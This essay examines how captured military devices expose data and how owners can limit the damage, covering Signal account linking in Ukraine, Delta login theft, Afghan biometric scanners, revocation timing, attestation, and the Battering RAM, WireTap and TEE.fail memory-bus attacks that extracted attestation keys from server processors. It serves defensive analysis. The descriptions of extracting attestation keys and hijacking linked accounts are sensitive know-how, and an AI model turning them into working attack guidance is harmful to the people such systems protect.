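Ukrainian troops rely heavily on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that lets a user read one account on several devices, such as a phone and a laptop. *Signals of Trouble* (Black, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how Sandworm had also worked to help Russian front-line forces link the Signal accounts on captured phones to computers it controlled. Those computers would then receive new messages too.

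The Russians can do this without breaking Signal's encryption, which protects messages as they travel between devices. After the linking, the Russian computer is one of the devices authorised to read them. Russia's intelligence services probably can't break the encryption, according to *Russia’s Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine’s Frontlines*, Black's commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

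The added computer keeps receiving messages even if someone switches off or destroys the phone. RUSI quotes a Ukrainian expert who said that when a soldier is killed or captured with his phone, the Russians read his group's messages "for another month". This is one expert's account, not a measured average, but it indicates how slowly some units react. It mostly endangers the other members of the group, whose own phones have not been captured.

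Such an intrusion is hard to notice because no central system monitors newly linked devices. Black advises users to check the list of linked devices in the app, but this helps little once the enemy has the phone. The report does not say how many captured phones the Russians linked in this way or what they read. It also describes attacks in which the Russians never touch the phone but trick the victim into linking the account. RUSI traces a deadly strike on Ukraine's 128th Mountain Assault Brigade in November 2023 to a soldier's compromised Signal account, but does not say that anyone had captured the phone.

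Hackers may take over messaging accounts remotely far more often than captors do so with a seized phone. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* cites a March 2026 warning from the FBI and CISA that Russian-linked hackers had compromised thousands of accounts on commercial messaging apps. The hackers could write to the victims' contacts under the victims' names. A captor with a soldier's phone could do the same, for instance to ask the rest of the unit where they are.

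### Stolen logins to Delta

Ukraine's battlefield information system, Delta, gives some idea of how much an enemy can reach through one person's login. In August 2022, Russian attackers built a fake Delta website and obtained the data of one user who logged in, a developer told The Record (*Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*). That December, attackers used a defence ministry employee's hacked email account to send Delta users malware disguised as a security update. A ministry spokesperson said the developers stopped this attack at the preparation stage.

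Between the two attacks, on 1 November, a pro-Russian group called Joker DPR claimed to have broken into Delta and published images and documents. The defence ministry replied the same day that its data was secure and it had detected no unauthorised breach (Petrenko, 2022, *Defence Ministry reports new Russian psyop against Ukraine's Armed Forces*). But The Record reports that the hackers had gained limited access. SecurityWeek cites the Ukrainian journalist Yuriy Butusov, who said the same but added that they had obtained nothing important.

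*Joker DPR and the Information War* (2023), from Recorded Future, the security company that also publishes The Record, offers an explanation that fits most of these statements. The group could have obtained nearly everything it published from individual users' accounts, through stolen logins or disloyal insiders. A login with a genuine password doesn't look like a break-in, so the ministry may have sincerely believed there had been none. Recorded Future also doubts that a group with access to the whole system would have announced it, because the Ukrainians would then have tried to shut it out. Ukraine formally adopted Delta three months later, which it probably would not have done after discovering a serious breach.

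Vitiuk told NPR that the army's systems are divided into segments, so someone with a captured tablet or stolen login would probably see only what its user could see. He added that Delta does not directly track Ukrainian troops. The published evidence from 2022 is consistent with this. The damage also depends on whose login is stolen, because a brigade commander's account is more useful to the enemy than a driver's.

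In November 2026, the Russian news site Infox reported that PalachPro, a self-described pro-Russian hacker, claimed to have obtained soldiers' personal data and the positions of units at the front from Delta. The personal data supposedly included call signs, phone numbers and the members of individual crews. The claim is unconfirmed, but if it is true, the hacker probably had an account with unusually wide access, many accounts, or a way into the servers, because one ordinary login would not easily explain access to all this data.

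### The scanners left in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan, captured devices endangered the people whose data they held more than the soldiers who had used them. American forces recorded Afghans' fingerprints, irises and faces with handheld scanners to identify insurgents and to vet people who worked with American forces. Some of the scanners were left behind when the Taliban took power in August 2021.

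In 2022, German security researchers bought scanners of this kind second-hand and found people's biometric records still stored on them. This does not establish what is on the scanners the Taliban have. Many Afghans feared that the Taliban would use the scanners to find those who had helped the Americans. Possession of a scanner does not prove that the Taliban used it this way, because they would also need to get it working, and its records would have to include the person they were looking for. Even a confirmed reprisal would not show that a scanner had led to it, because the Taliban could also identify former officials from payroll records or through informers.

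The American military can cancel a lost scanner's access to its central databases and give a soldier a new password, but an Afghan interpreter whose fingerprints are stored on the device can't change them. It is also difficult to warn everyone whose records were on the device, especially if nobody knows which records those were.

The only reliable protection is to limit what the scanner stores. It could send each scan to a distant database and receive only a yes or no, but then it would be useless without a connection. A patrol that expects to lose contact could carry a short list of wanted people and leave the records of interpreters and other employees at the base. Encryption would help too, unless the captor also gets the key. Designers of facial recognition systems will face the same problem, because a device that identifies people without a connection has to store something about each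 of them.

### Limiting what a lost device can reach

Revoking logins works better than revoking fingerprints, but it is slow if many devices share one key, as the NSA found with the GPS key exposed in China in 2001. If each device has its own key, the owner can cancel one without interrupting anyone else. An administrator is also likely to act sooner on a doubtful report of a loss if a mistake would cut off only one soldier.

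Limited access rights reduce the damage from a captured device before anyone knows it is missing. A drone that only sends video to Delta does not need permission to read other units' reports, and a company commander rarely needs the map of a front hundreds of kilometres away. These limits also make systems like Delta less useful, because their value lies largely in letting units see what their neighbours see. Giving most users a wide but less detailed view can restore some of that value.

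A second proof of identity, such as a one-time code, protects against a stolen password but may not help when the tablet itself is captured. If the password and the code generator are both on the tablet, the captor gets both. The Infamous Chisel malware searched for the files of a popular app that generates such codes. A separate token is safer as long as the soldier doesn't keep it in the tablet's case.

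Credentials that expire after a few hours can cut off a captured device even if nobody reports it missing. However, many systems renew credentials automatically while the device is connected, which would let a captor renew them too. Renewal has to require something the captor lacks, such as a PIN or an officer's approval. Jamming can also block renewal, so an owner could let an expired tablet keep showing the data already stored on it, including the map, but refuse it new data.

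A check on a tablet's software can help detect tampering by hackers, but a captured tablet that nobody has altered would pass. An allowlist, like the one for Starlink terminals in Ukraine, also admits a captured device until someone removes it from the list.

### From capture to revocation

The SBU has not said when the Russians captured each tablet or when the Ukrainians cut it off. The times in this example are invented, but the order of events would be much the same in a real loss.

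| Time | Event | What the captor can do |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Soldiers retreat and leave behind an unlocked tablet | Read what the tablet stores |
| 06:20 | The captor connects it to the network | Use the soldier's account |
| 08:00 | The unit notices that the tablet is missing | Use the soldier's account |
| 08:40 | The report reaches an administrator | Use the soldier's account |
| 09:20 | The administrator revokes the tablet's credential | Use only servers that have not received the revocation |
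| 12:20 | The last field server reconnects and receives it | Read only what the captor has already copied |

The captor can use the main server for three hours. For an hour and 40 minutes of that time, nobody on the owner's side knows about the loss. A faster administrator could save at most 40 minutes, so the owner would gain more by getting the unit to check its equipment sooner. Soldiers also have to feel safe reporting a loss. If a commander punishes soldiers for every missing tablet, a soldier who loses one may spend the morning looking for it before telling anyone.

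As a rough model, the captor's gain is S + r × T, where S is the value of the data stored on the device, r is the hourly value of what the captor can access through it, and T is the number of hours until revocation takes effect. Encrypting the data and limiting what is loaded onto the device reduce S. Limited access rights reduce r, and prompt reporting and short-lived credentials reduce T. For the Afghan scanners, nearly all the harm to third parties came from the stored data, which revocation could not protect. For a phone in a busy Signal group, r × T can soon exceed S, particularly if revocation takes a month.

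The model no longer holds once the captor gains a second way in. A linked Russian computer can keep reading a Signal account after the phone is gone, and malicious software that has spread from a tablet to another machine can keep running without the tablet. The owner must then find and revoke everything the lost device authorised or infected after its capture. Systems can make this easier by recording each new linked device and refusing to add one without approval from elsewhere. In the example, blocking new devices at 06:20 would have been more useful than a perfect revocation at 09:20.

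### Devices that query a remote model

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling* describes Avengers, an AI platform already included in Delta that automatically detects tanks and other enemy vehicles. An international company spent two months checking Delta, including Avengers, against more than 160 security requirements and found no deviations. The announcement does not specify where the Avengers model runs or how quickly administrators can revoke a lost tablet's access. It does note that Delta's mobile app works offline, so some data must remain on the device after its access ends.

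If the model runs in a data centre, a captor with the tablet can get the model's answers but not its weights, and only until the owner revokes the credential. Suppose the service accepts 60 questions an hour from each device. In the example, the captor could ask 180 questions before the revocation at 09:20. If nobody reported the loss for 30 days, the captor could ask 43,200, which might be enough to train a useful imitation of a narrow model. If the credential expired at 07:00 and renewing it required a PIN, the captor could ask only 40 and would lose access an hour before the unit noticed that the tablet was missing.

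Forty questions could still do a lot of harm if the model can search the army's documents. A captor reading reports one at a time, in a foreign language, might learn little in 40 minutes, but a model could summarise hundreds of them in one answer, which makes r much larger. If the model searches with its own wide permissions instead of the soldier's, it could also bypass the segmentation Vitiuk described. The service should therefore check the soldier's access rights before giving the model a document, because a model that has been given a secret report may reveal it in an answer.

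The captor might also use the tablet to feed the model false information, such as invented sightings of tanks. Revoking the credential stops new reports but does not remove the old ones, so the owner needs records of which device sent each report and when. Those records would also show every question the captor asked and every answer the model gave. The owner would not have such records for a captured drone with the model on board.

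## Attestation and the attacks of 2025 on its keys

Attestation lets headquarters withhold a model's decryption key until a distant computer has shown which software it is running. In 2025, researchers used cheap equipment to defeat the protections for attestation's secret keys on some Intel and AMD server processors. The attacks required physical access to the machines, which a captor would have.

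### One field computer, step by step

Suppose that a computer in an army vehicle stores an encrypted target-recognition model but not the key to decrypt it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describe how a manufacturer can use attestation to protect a model in this way. For the army's computer, it could work like this:

1. Before the army issues the computer, the maker fixes a secret signing key in its security chip. Headquarters keeps the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.
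2. At start-up, each program takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, from the permanent code in the chip up to the AI software. The security chip keeps a record of the fingerprints.
3. Headquarters sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the record and the challenge together, and the computer sends them back.
5. Headquarters checks the signature and the challenge, and compares the record with its list of approved values.
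6. If everything matches, headquarters sends the key that decrypts the model, or lets the computer into the network.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short number calculated from a program's contents. Changing even one character of the program gives a different hash. The chip combines each new fingerprint with the existing record and hashes the result, so the new record is H(old record, new fingerprint). A malicious program that starts late in the sequence can add to the record, but it can't remove the fingerprint that an earlier program took of it.

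The challenge prevents a captor from recording a correct reply, altering the software, and sending the recording later. A timestamp could serve the same purpose, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many trusted execution environments have no reliable clock of their own. A challenge needs no clock, but it needs a working two-way link, which jamming can cut.

Even a fresh reply may contain old measurements. If the computer measured its programs at start-up and an attacker changed one in memory an hour later, the chip could still sign the original measurements.

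The American military already has much of the necessary hardware. Since 2014, its rules have called for the computers it buys to include a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module or TPM, according to NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024). The TPM records what the computer loads but doesn't block bad software, so something else has to act on the record. When the NSA wrote its guidance, no finished product combined attestation with automatic decisions about network access. The agency's own prototype could alert an administrator to changes but could not decide whether to admit a device. Few vendors published the fingerprints of their software, so administrators had to work out the approved values themselves.

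This would be a lot of work for a drone fleet whose developers keep retraining the model. Every new version has a new fingerprint, and if a unit installs a version before headquarters has approved it, headquarters will refuse a healthy drone. The NSA recommended several further uses of the TPM but did not require them, because it believed some could make devices unavailable for certain missions.

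### What a correct reply cannot show

Attestation identifies a device and its software, but it can't show who is holding the device. If enemy soldiers find the vehicle and leave its computer unopened, the chip still has the same key and records the same fingerprints. The computer gives a correct reply, and headquarters sends the enemy the key to the model. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an organisation should not admit every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer, and may want to admit only the ones it owns. That rule would still admit the captured computer, which is on the army's list.

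The owner therefore has to add a safeguard that depends on the people around the device, such as an operator's PIN. A PIN works well for a computer in a vehicle because a soldier can enter it at every start-up. A drone has nobody aboard to enter one. Its operator can log in before launch, but anyone who captures the drone while it is powered on may be able to use the same session.

A tamper sensor can erase the signing key when someone opens the case, after which the computer can't answer any challenge. If a captor leaves the case shut, the sensor isn't triggered, and headquarters depends on someone reporting the loss.

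Headquarters also can't use attestation to take back a key it has already sent. It can refuse the next request, but this helps only if the computer has lost power and needs the key again.

A drone design from November 2026, *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication and Key Agreement Scheme for UAV Networks*, has the same weakness. It derives each drone's secret from tiny manufacturing differences in its chip, so the drone doesn't have to store the secret. The paper acknowledges that a captor can still recover it. The captor learns nothing about the other drones' secrets, but those drones reject the captured one only after the ground station has detected the capture and revoked its identity. The paper also argues that nobody can transfer the secret to other hardware, which is hard to reconcile with its admission that a captor can recover the whole secret.

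### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Cloud companies use trusted execution environments to reassure customers who rent their servers. The processor encrypts the customer's data in memory so the cloud company's software can't read it, and signs an attestation that the customer's program is running under this protection. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a shared server.

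All three attacks used a small piece of hardware connected to the server's memory. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium built the Battering RAM module for less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it compromised both SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, which extracted the key that SGX uses for attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they then extended their work to the newer DDR5 memory.

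| Attack | Protections affected | Server memory | Stated equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia Confidential Computing indirectly | DDR5 | Under $1,000 |

Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand and think a hobbyist could do the same. This makes it harder to argue that only a wealthy state could attack these processors, although the attack also depended on the researchers' skill.

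The researchers took attestation keys from Intel machines that had all the latest security updates and a fully trusted status. With such a key, they could sign a false statement that a program was running under Intel's protection. A customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

The result for Nvidia followed from the one for Intel. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors have their own attestation, but in the systems that the researchers examined, customers also relied on Intel's. The researchers presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own and ran AI work with no protection. On AMD's latest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a new feature meant to hide the virtual machine's encrypted memory from the server's other software.

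*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system. A dishonest cloud operator has this control because it chooses the operating system.

Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a change in how the processors encrypt memory. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server version protects up to a terabyte, with weaker guarantees. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

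### The vendors' reply

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that this type of physical attack is out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones and many small computers, also said its guarantees don't cover physical access, according to Red Hot Cyber's account of Battering RAM.

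The vendors have said that these processors aren't designed to resist physical attacks. That position is defensible for a server in a guarded building, where the cloud company can keep strangers away from the memory. But Chuang and colleagues found customers who had bought the technology so that they wouldn't have to trust whoever ran the building. An army makes a similar mistake if it installs one of these processors in a vehicle and expects it to resist a captor, and it can't expect the vendors to fix the processor when someone demonstrates an attack.

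A programme manager therefore shouldn't count such a processor as anti-tamper protection just because it has a trusted execution environment. Birkholz and colleagues rate these environments as moderate protection for attestation keys. Their highest level requires specialised hardware that resists attackers who open the chip, disturb its power supply or measure its side channels. Equipment that an army expects to lose needs that highest level, or a plan that still works after the enemy has the key.

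Such a plan has to limit what a captor can do with one stolen key. If headquarters accepts a correct reply from any genuine Intel processor, a captor who extracts the key from one captured server can use it to make other computers look trustworthy, including computers the army never owned. If headquarters accepts replies only from the individual processors it has registered, the captor can impersonate only the captured server, and only until somebody removes it from the allowlist.

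Chuang and colleagues report that since TEE.fail, some operators have adopted such lists of individual devices, while others now check that a server is in a secure data centre. The location check is no use for a vehicle that moves around a battlefield. A list suits an army much better, because an army normally knows the serial number of everything it issues. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a similar approach for organisations in general, in which they endorse their own machines in addition to the manufacturer's endorsement.

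### How far the results apply to field devices

The researchers tested servers, so their results apply most directly to servers with the same processors in a command post or large vehicle. They did not show that the same equipment would work on a drone. The Jetson computers in Russian drones don't use SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP. Their memory chips are also soldered in place, which makes a captor's work slower and riskier than it is with a server's socketed memory modules.

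That doesn't make the drone's computer safer overall. The researchers at least had to overcome the servers' memory encryption, which Arm's TrustZone lacks.

Designers of field devices have two advantages. TEE.fail requires control of the operating system, and secure boot can stop a captor from gaining it by installing an altered one. A designer can also keep the signing key inside a separate security chip, so that it never enters the main memory. But the NSA warns that someone who probes the connection between a separate TPM and the rest of the computer may be able to read the disk's encryption key. It recommends also requiring a PIN, but a drone's operator can't enter one after the drone has been captured behind enemy lines.

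### Repairs and new results in 2026

*TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware repair is unrealistic this year. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but the company discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Designers would need a way to combine its stronger encryption with the speed and capacity that servers need.

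*YAVIN* (2026) proposes future edge hardware with a protected area in the memory as well as the processor, and assumes that an attacker can watch and alter everything that passes between them. This addresses the right weakness for a device that the enemy may capture, but the research design requires new chips, so it can't help equipment already in use.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described an attack on AMD's Milan server processors, which are several years old. The attack uses only software, so an attacker may not need physical access. It extracted the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys. The secret is fixed in the chip, so the owner can't replace it. An army that keeps its best model in a rented data centre should therefore ask which processors the data centre uses, even if no enemy can get inside.

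### Swarms that treat silence as capture

Checking drones one at a time is slow in a large swarm, so researchers have designed protocols in which drones check or pass on one another's attestations. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 such protocols for drones and other networked devices. Many offer no protection against someone who takes a device apart. In one of them, SIMPLE+, all the devices share two keys, so a captor who opened a single drone could impersonate any drone in the swarm. If each drone had its own key, the captor could impersonate only the drone that was opened.

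Some protocols also treat a long enough silence from a device as evidence of capture, on the assumption that an attacker has to take the device offline to open it. *ESAU* (2026) describes an early example, DARPA (unrelated to the American defence agency). Each device regularly sends its neighbours a short message, called a heartbeat, and the neighbours report the device if a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time.

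Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer (2017), in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks*, point out that a single lost message could cause DARPA to classify the entire network as compromised. In their own design, one device regularly issues a new secret, which the others pass along. To receive it, a device must show that it has the previous one. A device that stays offline for a whole period misses a secret and can't obtain any later ones, so the network shuts it out without anyone having to report it missing. This is close to an expiring authorisation that the swarm renews by itself.

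Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer measured their software on small microcontrollers and then simulated networks of them. With fixed connections, a new secret reached 500,000 devices in less than 2.3 seconds. Moving devices were much harder to keep in contact. In another simulation, devices wandered at random around a square kilometre, with a radio range of 50 metres and a new secret every 2.5 minutes. A network of 60 devices ran for an average of 2.4 days before it wrongly excluded a healthy one, and networks of more than 90 ran for weeks. These exclusions usually happened because a single device had wandered out of range of all the others, so faster computers would not have prevented them.

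Those figures would be excellent for drones that fly for an hour, but the simulation did not include an enemy jamming the radios. Suppose jamming gives each drone a 1 percent chance of missing any one secret. Over the 24 periods in an hour's flight, each drone would have about a 21 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁴) of missing at least one, so a swarm of 100 would wrongly exclude about 21 healthy drones. A longer period would reduce these errors but give a captor more time before the swarm reacted.

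The right period also depends on how quickly a captor can work. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer expected physical attacks to take hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory, and chose settings that would detect any attack lasting more than ten minutes. Schneier's post describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. That attack was on a server, but if attacks on field devices became as quick, these settings would miss them. Silence also doesn't reveal a captor who leaves the drone running within radio range, or who measures its emissions without switching it off. Ahmadi and colleagues found that few protocols address attacks that measure emissions in this way.

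*PADS* (2018) handles silence more cautiously, labeling an unreachable device "unknown" and reserving "compromised" for one whose reply shows it is running the wrong software. This distinction could prevent a lot of self-inflicted damage in a military swarm. The other drones could stop sharing secrets with an unknown drone but let it finish its mission, then readmit it after a fresh check by its operator. However, some of the unknown drones would really be in enemy hands.

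Drones that are often out of contact could also measure themselves on a schedule and deliver the results later. *ERASMUS* (2017) suggests this for swarms whose members move around a lot. These measurements would help the owner examine a drone that comes back after hours out of contact, but not one that never returns.

More recent work focuses more on what a drone does after joining the swarm. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that a captured drone may behave normally at first and send false data later, so it recommends that other drones keep checking the drone's behaviour against their own observations. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), a design for reconnaissance drones that use language models, flags any drone whose expected reports stop arriving, though long jamming can delay the evidence.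 The design also assumes that an attacker can't forge a drone's identity, but a captor with an unaltered drone wouldn't need a forged identity.

There is little evidence of how any of this would work in combat. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer left tests on delivery drones for future work, and no army appears to have published a trial of swarm attestation under jamming. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) still lists unreliable radio links as a threat to attestation for small drones, and predicts that the keys will be hard to manage in large fleets.

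Heartbeats would also reveal the positions of drones that rely on radio silence. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer's devices sent only about 114 bytes in each period, but even a short transmission can help an enemy find a drone. A drone without a radio, such as the Molniya, could not take part in a swarm protocol.

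## Nuclear weapon locks and mines that deactivate themselves

Swarms that shut out silent drones are still mostly a research idea, but two older kinds of weapon have needed no shutdown signal for decades. American nuclear weapons with coded locks stay inert until someone enters the right code, and some landmines stop working when a timer or battery runs out. In either case, the owner doesn't have to notice the loss or reach the weapon by radio.

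### Locks for weapons on allied bases

By the early 1960s, the United States kept nuclear weapons in several allied countries, some on aircraft that allied pilots would fly. An American inspection team visiting Germany and Turkey saw one of these aircraft on the runway, loaded with working nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield told the team that he would shoot the pilot if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, and Harold Agnew, a nuclear weapons physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

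President John F. Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements complied with American law. The memorandum *NATO Nuclear Safeguards* records that a task force reassured him in 1961 that the weapons were adequately protected against hostile seizure, but he evidently wanted more. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending nuclear weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025), a computer scientist's study of the public record on the locks, traces the decision to two worries. The host country might take the weapons, or Soviet-bloc troops might overrun a base before the Americans could use or remove them.

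Kennedy's order of 6 June 1962, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), committed the government to buying locks, or "permissive links", for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American troops. Engineers now know them as permissive action links. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memorandum a week earlier with four possible aims for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before:

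1. Stop a single deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seizes it by force.

Wiesner warned that the equipment then available could not fully achieve the fourth aim, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get around the lock. He recommended research on such a weapon. In the meantime, he thought the government could fit simpler locks to all the weapons in Europe by August 1964 for about $23 million.

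His plan had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear missile that troops might station close to the front. An advancing enemy would have been more likely to overrun it than a bomb at an air base, but its size and position made it particularly difficult to protect. Designers of small drones face much the same problem, because the devices most exposed to capture have the least room for protection.

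Fitting the locks took far longer than Wiesner had hoped. When two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no permissive action links. Some commanders in those countries wanted the weapons. The US took two more years to finish fitting the locks, and in 1981 about half of its nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks rather than newer electronic ones.

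### A weapon that stays off

Most details of the locks are secret, but a few features are public. Someone must enter a code before the weapon can be armed. Later versions disable the weapon after a limited number of wrong codes, so a captor cannot try every combination. Guards who are about to lose a weapon can also disable it. With the most advanced locks, trying to bypass the lock permanently disables the weapon, and the owner has to send it back to the factory for reassembly.

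In the 1980s, specialists believed that a captor could not detonate a locked nuclear weapon without the code, even with the weapon's drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. No public test of that belief exists. Admiral Gerald Miller had told Congress more cautiously in 1976 that the locks would "reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation".

A locked weapon is inert until it receives permission, so it stays inert if an enemy captures it. A remote wipe can fail if the antenna is broken or the loss is reported late, but the lock still works in both cases. Allowlists apply the same principle to a network by refusing service to any device the owner has not approved.

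The protection depends on keeping the code away from the weapon. Some American air bases held codes, apparently in encrypted form, and these were among the first things their staff had to destroy in an emergency. The crew of the spy plane that landed in China in 2001 likewise had to destroy their cipher keys.

Senior officers resisted the locks for years but came to see an advantage in them. With the locks, they could spread the weapons over more places in a crisis and still control their use. Spreading the weapons out made them harder for an enemy to destroy or capture. Likewise, a drone commander might be willing to send a better AI model to the front if a captor could not run it.

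The US Navy did not use permissive action links on its weapons at sea. Foreign troops had no custody of those weapons and an enemy was unlikely to capture them, so a lock would have added little protection. Messages to a submerged submarine were unreliable, so a lock would also have added a serious risk of blocking a legitimate launch. The Navy relied on procedures that involved much of the crew, and only later fitted its submarines with a technical control.

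### The fear of blocking a launch

Wiesner thought the locks were simple enough that they would not make the weapons less reliable. But a weapon would not work if its number failed to arrive from headquarters. He argued that any channel able to carry the order to fire could also carry the number. If that was not reassuring enough, the government could give the numbers to the American officer guarding the weapons. The weapons would then be as ready as they were before the locks, but control over them would also be as weak as before. The government would be most tempted to do this when war seemed close, which is also when an enemy would be most likely to overrun the base.

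Some of the resistance was political. According to Bellovin, senior generals considered Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

A long dispute over Minuteman, the American nuclear missile kept in underground silos, concerns the same fear of delay. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded the disarmament group Global Zero, claimed that the missiles' unlocking code was eight zeros until 1977. He believed the Air Force worried more about delayed launches than unauthorised ones. When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether the claim about the code was true, the military replied that "a code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

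Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual gave zeros as the normal setting of the code switches on the launch panel, and the crew's launch checklist had no step for changing them. By 1978, the checklist had a step for entering a code that would arrive with the launch order. According to a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, the command had removed the unlocking code from the launch centres so that one member of each two-person crew could safely sleep on duty.

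The 1973 manual does not settle the matter by itself, because the switches on the new panel also had a normal setting that was not the code. The command's history is better evidence, because if the command took the code out of the launch centres in 1977, the crews must have had it within reach until then. The Air Force's denial could still be literally true if, for example, the panel sent the missile some other stored code when its switches were at zero. Even so, a crew could have unlocked its missiles without receiving anything from outside, which is the more serious part of Blair's claim.

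Bellovin credits the change to Blair, who had complained to Congress, while Blair himself stresses the plan to let crews sleep.

Kennedy's 1962 order did not require locks on Minuteman missiles, since it covered only weapons in NATO commands. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on the locks until officials had considered a feasibility report. A launch now requires codes, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the missiles.

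Soldiers who fear a lock will fail them in battle may keep the code beside it. A Ukrainian drone team could do this by writing the PIN for its VGI-9 targeting system on the airframe. The lock would still work as designed, but anyone who captured the drone could open it.

### Mines that run out of power

An army wants a mine to work for a while without any communication and then stop, so that it doesn't later kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10 percent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 activated mines still works after 120 days.

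If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days, but at most ten could still work after 120 days. In that worst case, the backup would have to disable 99 percent of the mines that the self-destruct mechanism had failed to destroy.

The backup is usually a battery that runs down. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part that the mine needs, such as a battery. This is a good backup because nothing has to happen at the right moment. Even if the timer fails, a mine that needs electricity to explode can't do so as intended once its battery is flat. By contrast, a flat battery prevents a drone from erasing its own memory.

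The same limits apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the mines are inside a marked, guarded and fenced area. The protocol requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to self-destruct or self-neutralise, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no failure rates for them. States could delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already made. The protocol also prohibits self-deactivating mines with anti-handling devices that can still work after the mine deactivates, because such a device could kill someone removing a mine that no longer reacts to footsteps.

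### What happened in Kuwait

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, five years before states agreed on these limits. They could set most types to destroy themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon put the reliability of the self-destruct mechanism at 99.99 percent and that of the battery backup at more than 99.999 percent. At 99.99 percent, about 12 of the 118,000 mines should have failed to self-destruct.

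Clearance workers found 1,977 in one part of Kuwait alone, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002). They worked for Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), an American company that Kuwait had hired to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. The Pentagon's own tests and manuals also contained much higher failure rates than the official figure, though they did not all measure the same thing:

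| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's official rate | 0.01 percent fail to self-destruct |
| Nearly 67,000 mines tested at a proving ground over 14 years | No live mines left |
| Army field manual, 1998 | 2 to 5 percent fail to self-destruct |
| Army study of an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, 2000 | More than 7 or 10 percent duds, depending on the fuze |
| Test of the Volcano mine system | 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one was a dud that could explode |
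| CMS's sector of Kuwait | 1,977 duds, equal to 1.7 percent of all the mines used in the war |

If the Pentagon's count of mines is right, the 1.7 percent is a minimum, because it leaves out duds in the other six sectors and in Iraq. If all seven sectors had contained as many duds as CMS's sector, the total would have been nearly 12 percent, slightly above the protocol's later limit of 10 percent. But nobody knows whether they did, and about half of the duds in CMS's sector were anti-tank mines, which that limit does not cover. The figures therefore discredit the Pentagon's 0.01 percent, but they do not show that the mines would have broken the protocol's 30-day limit.

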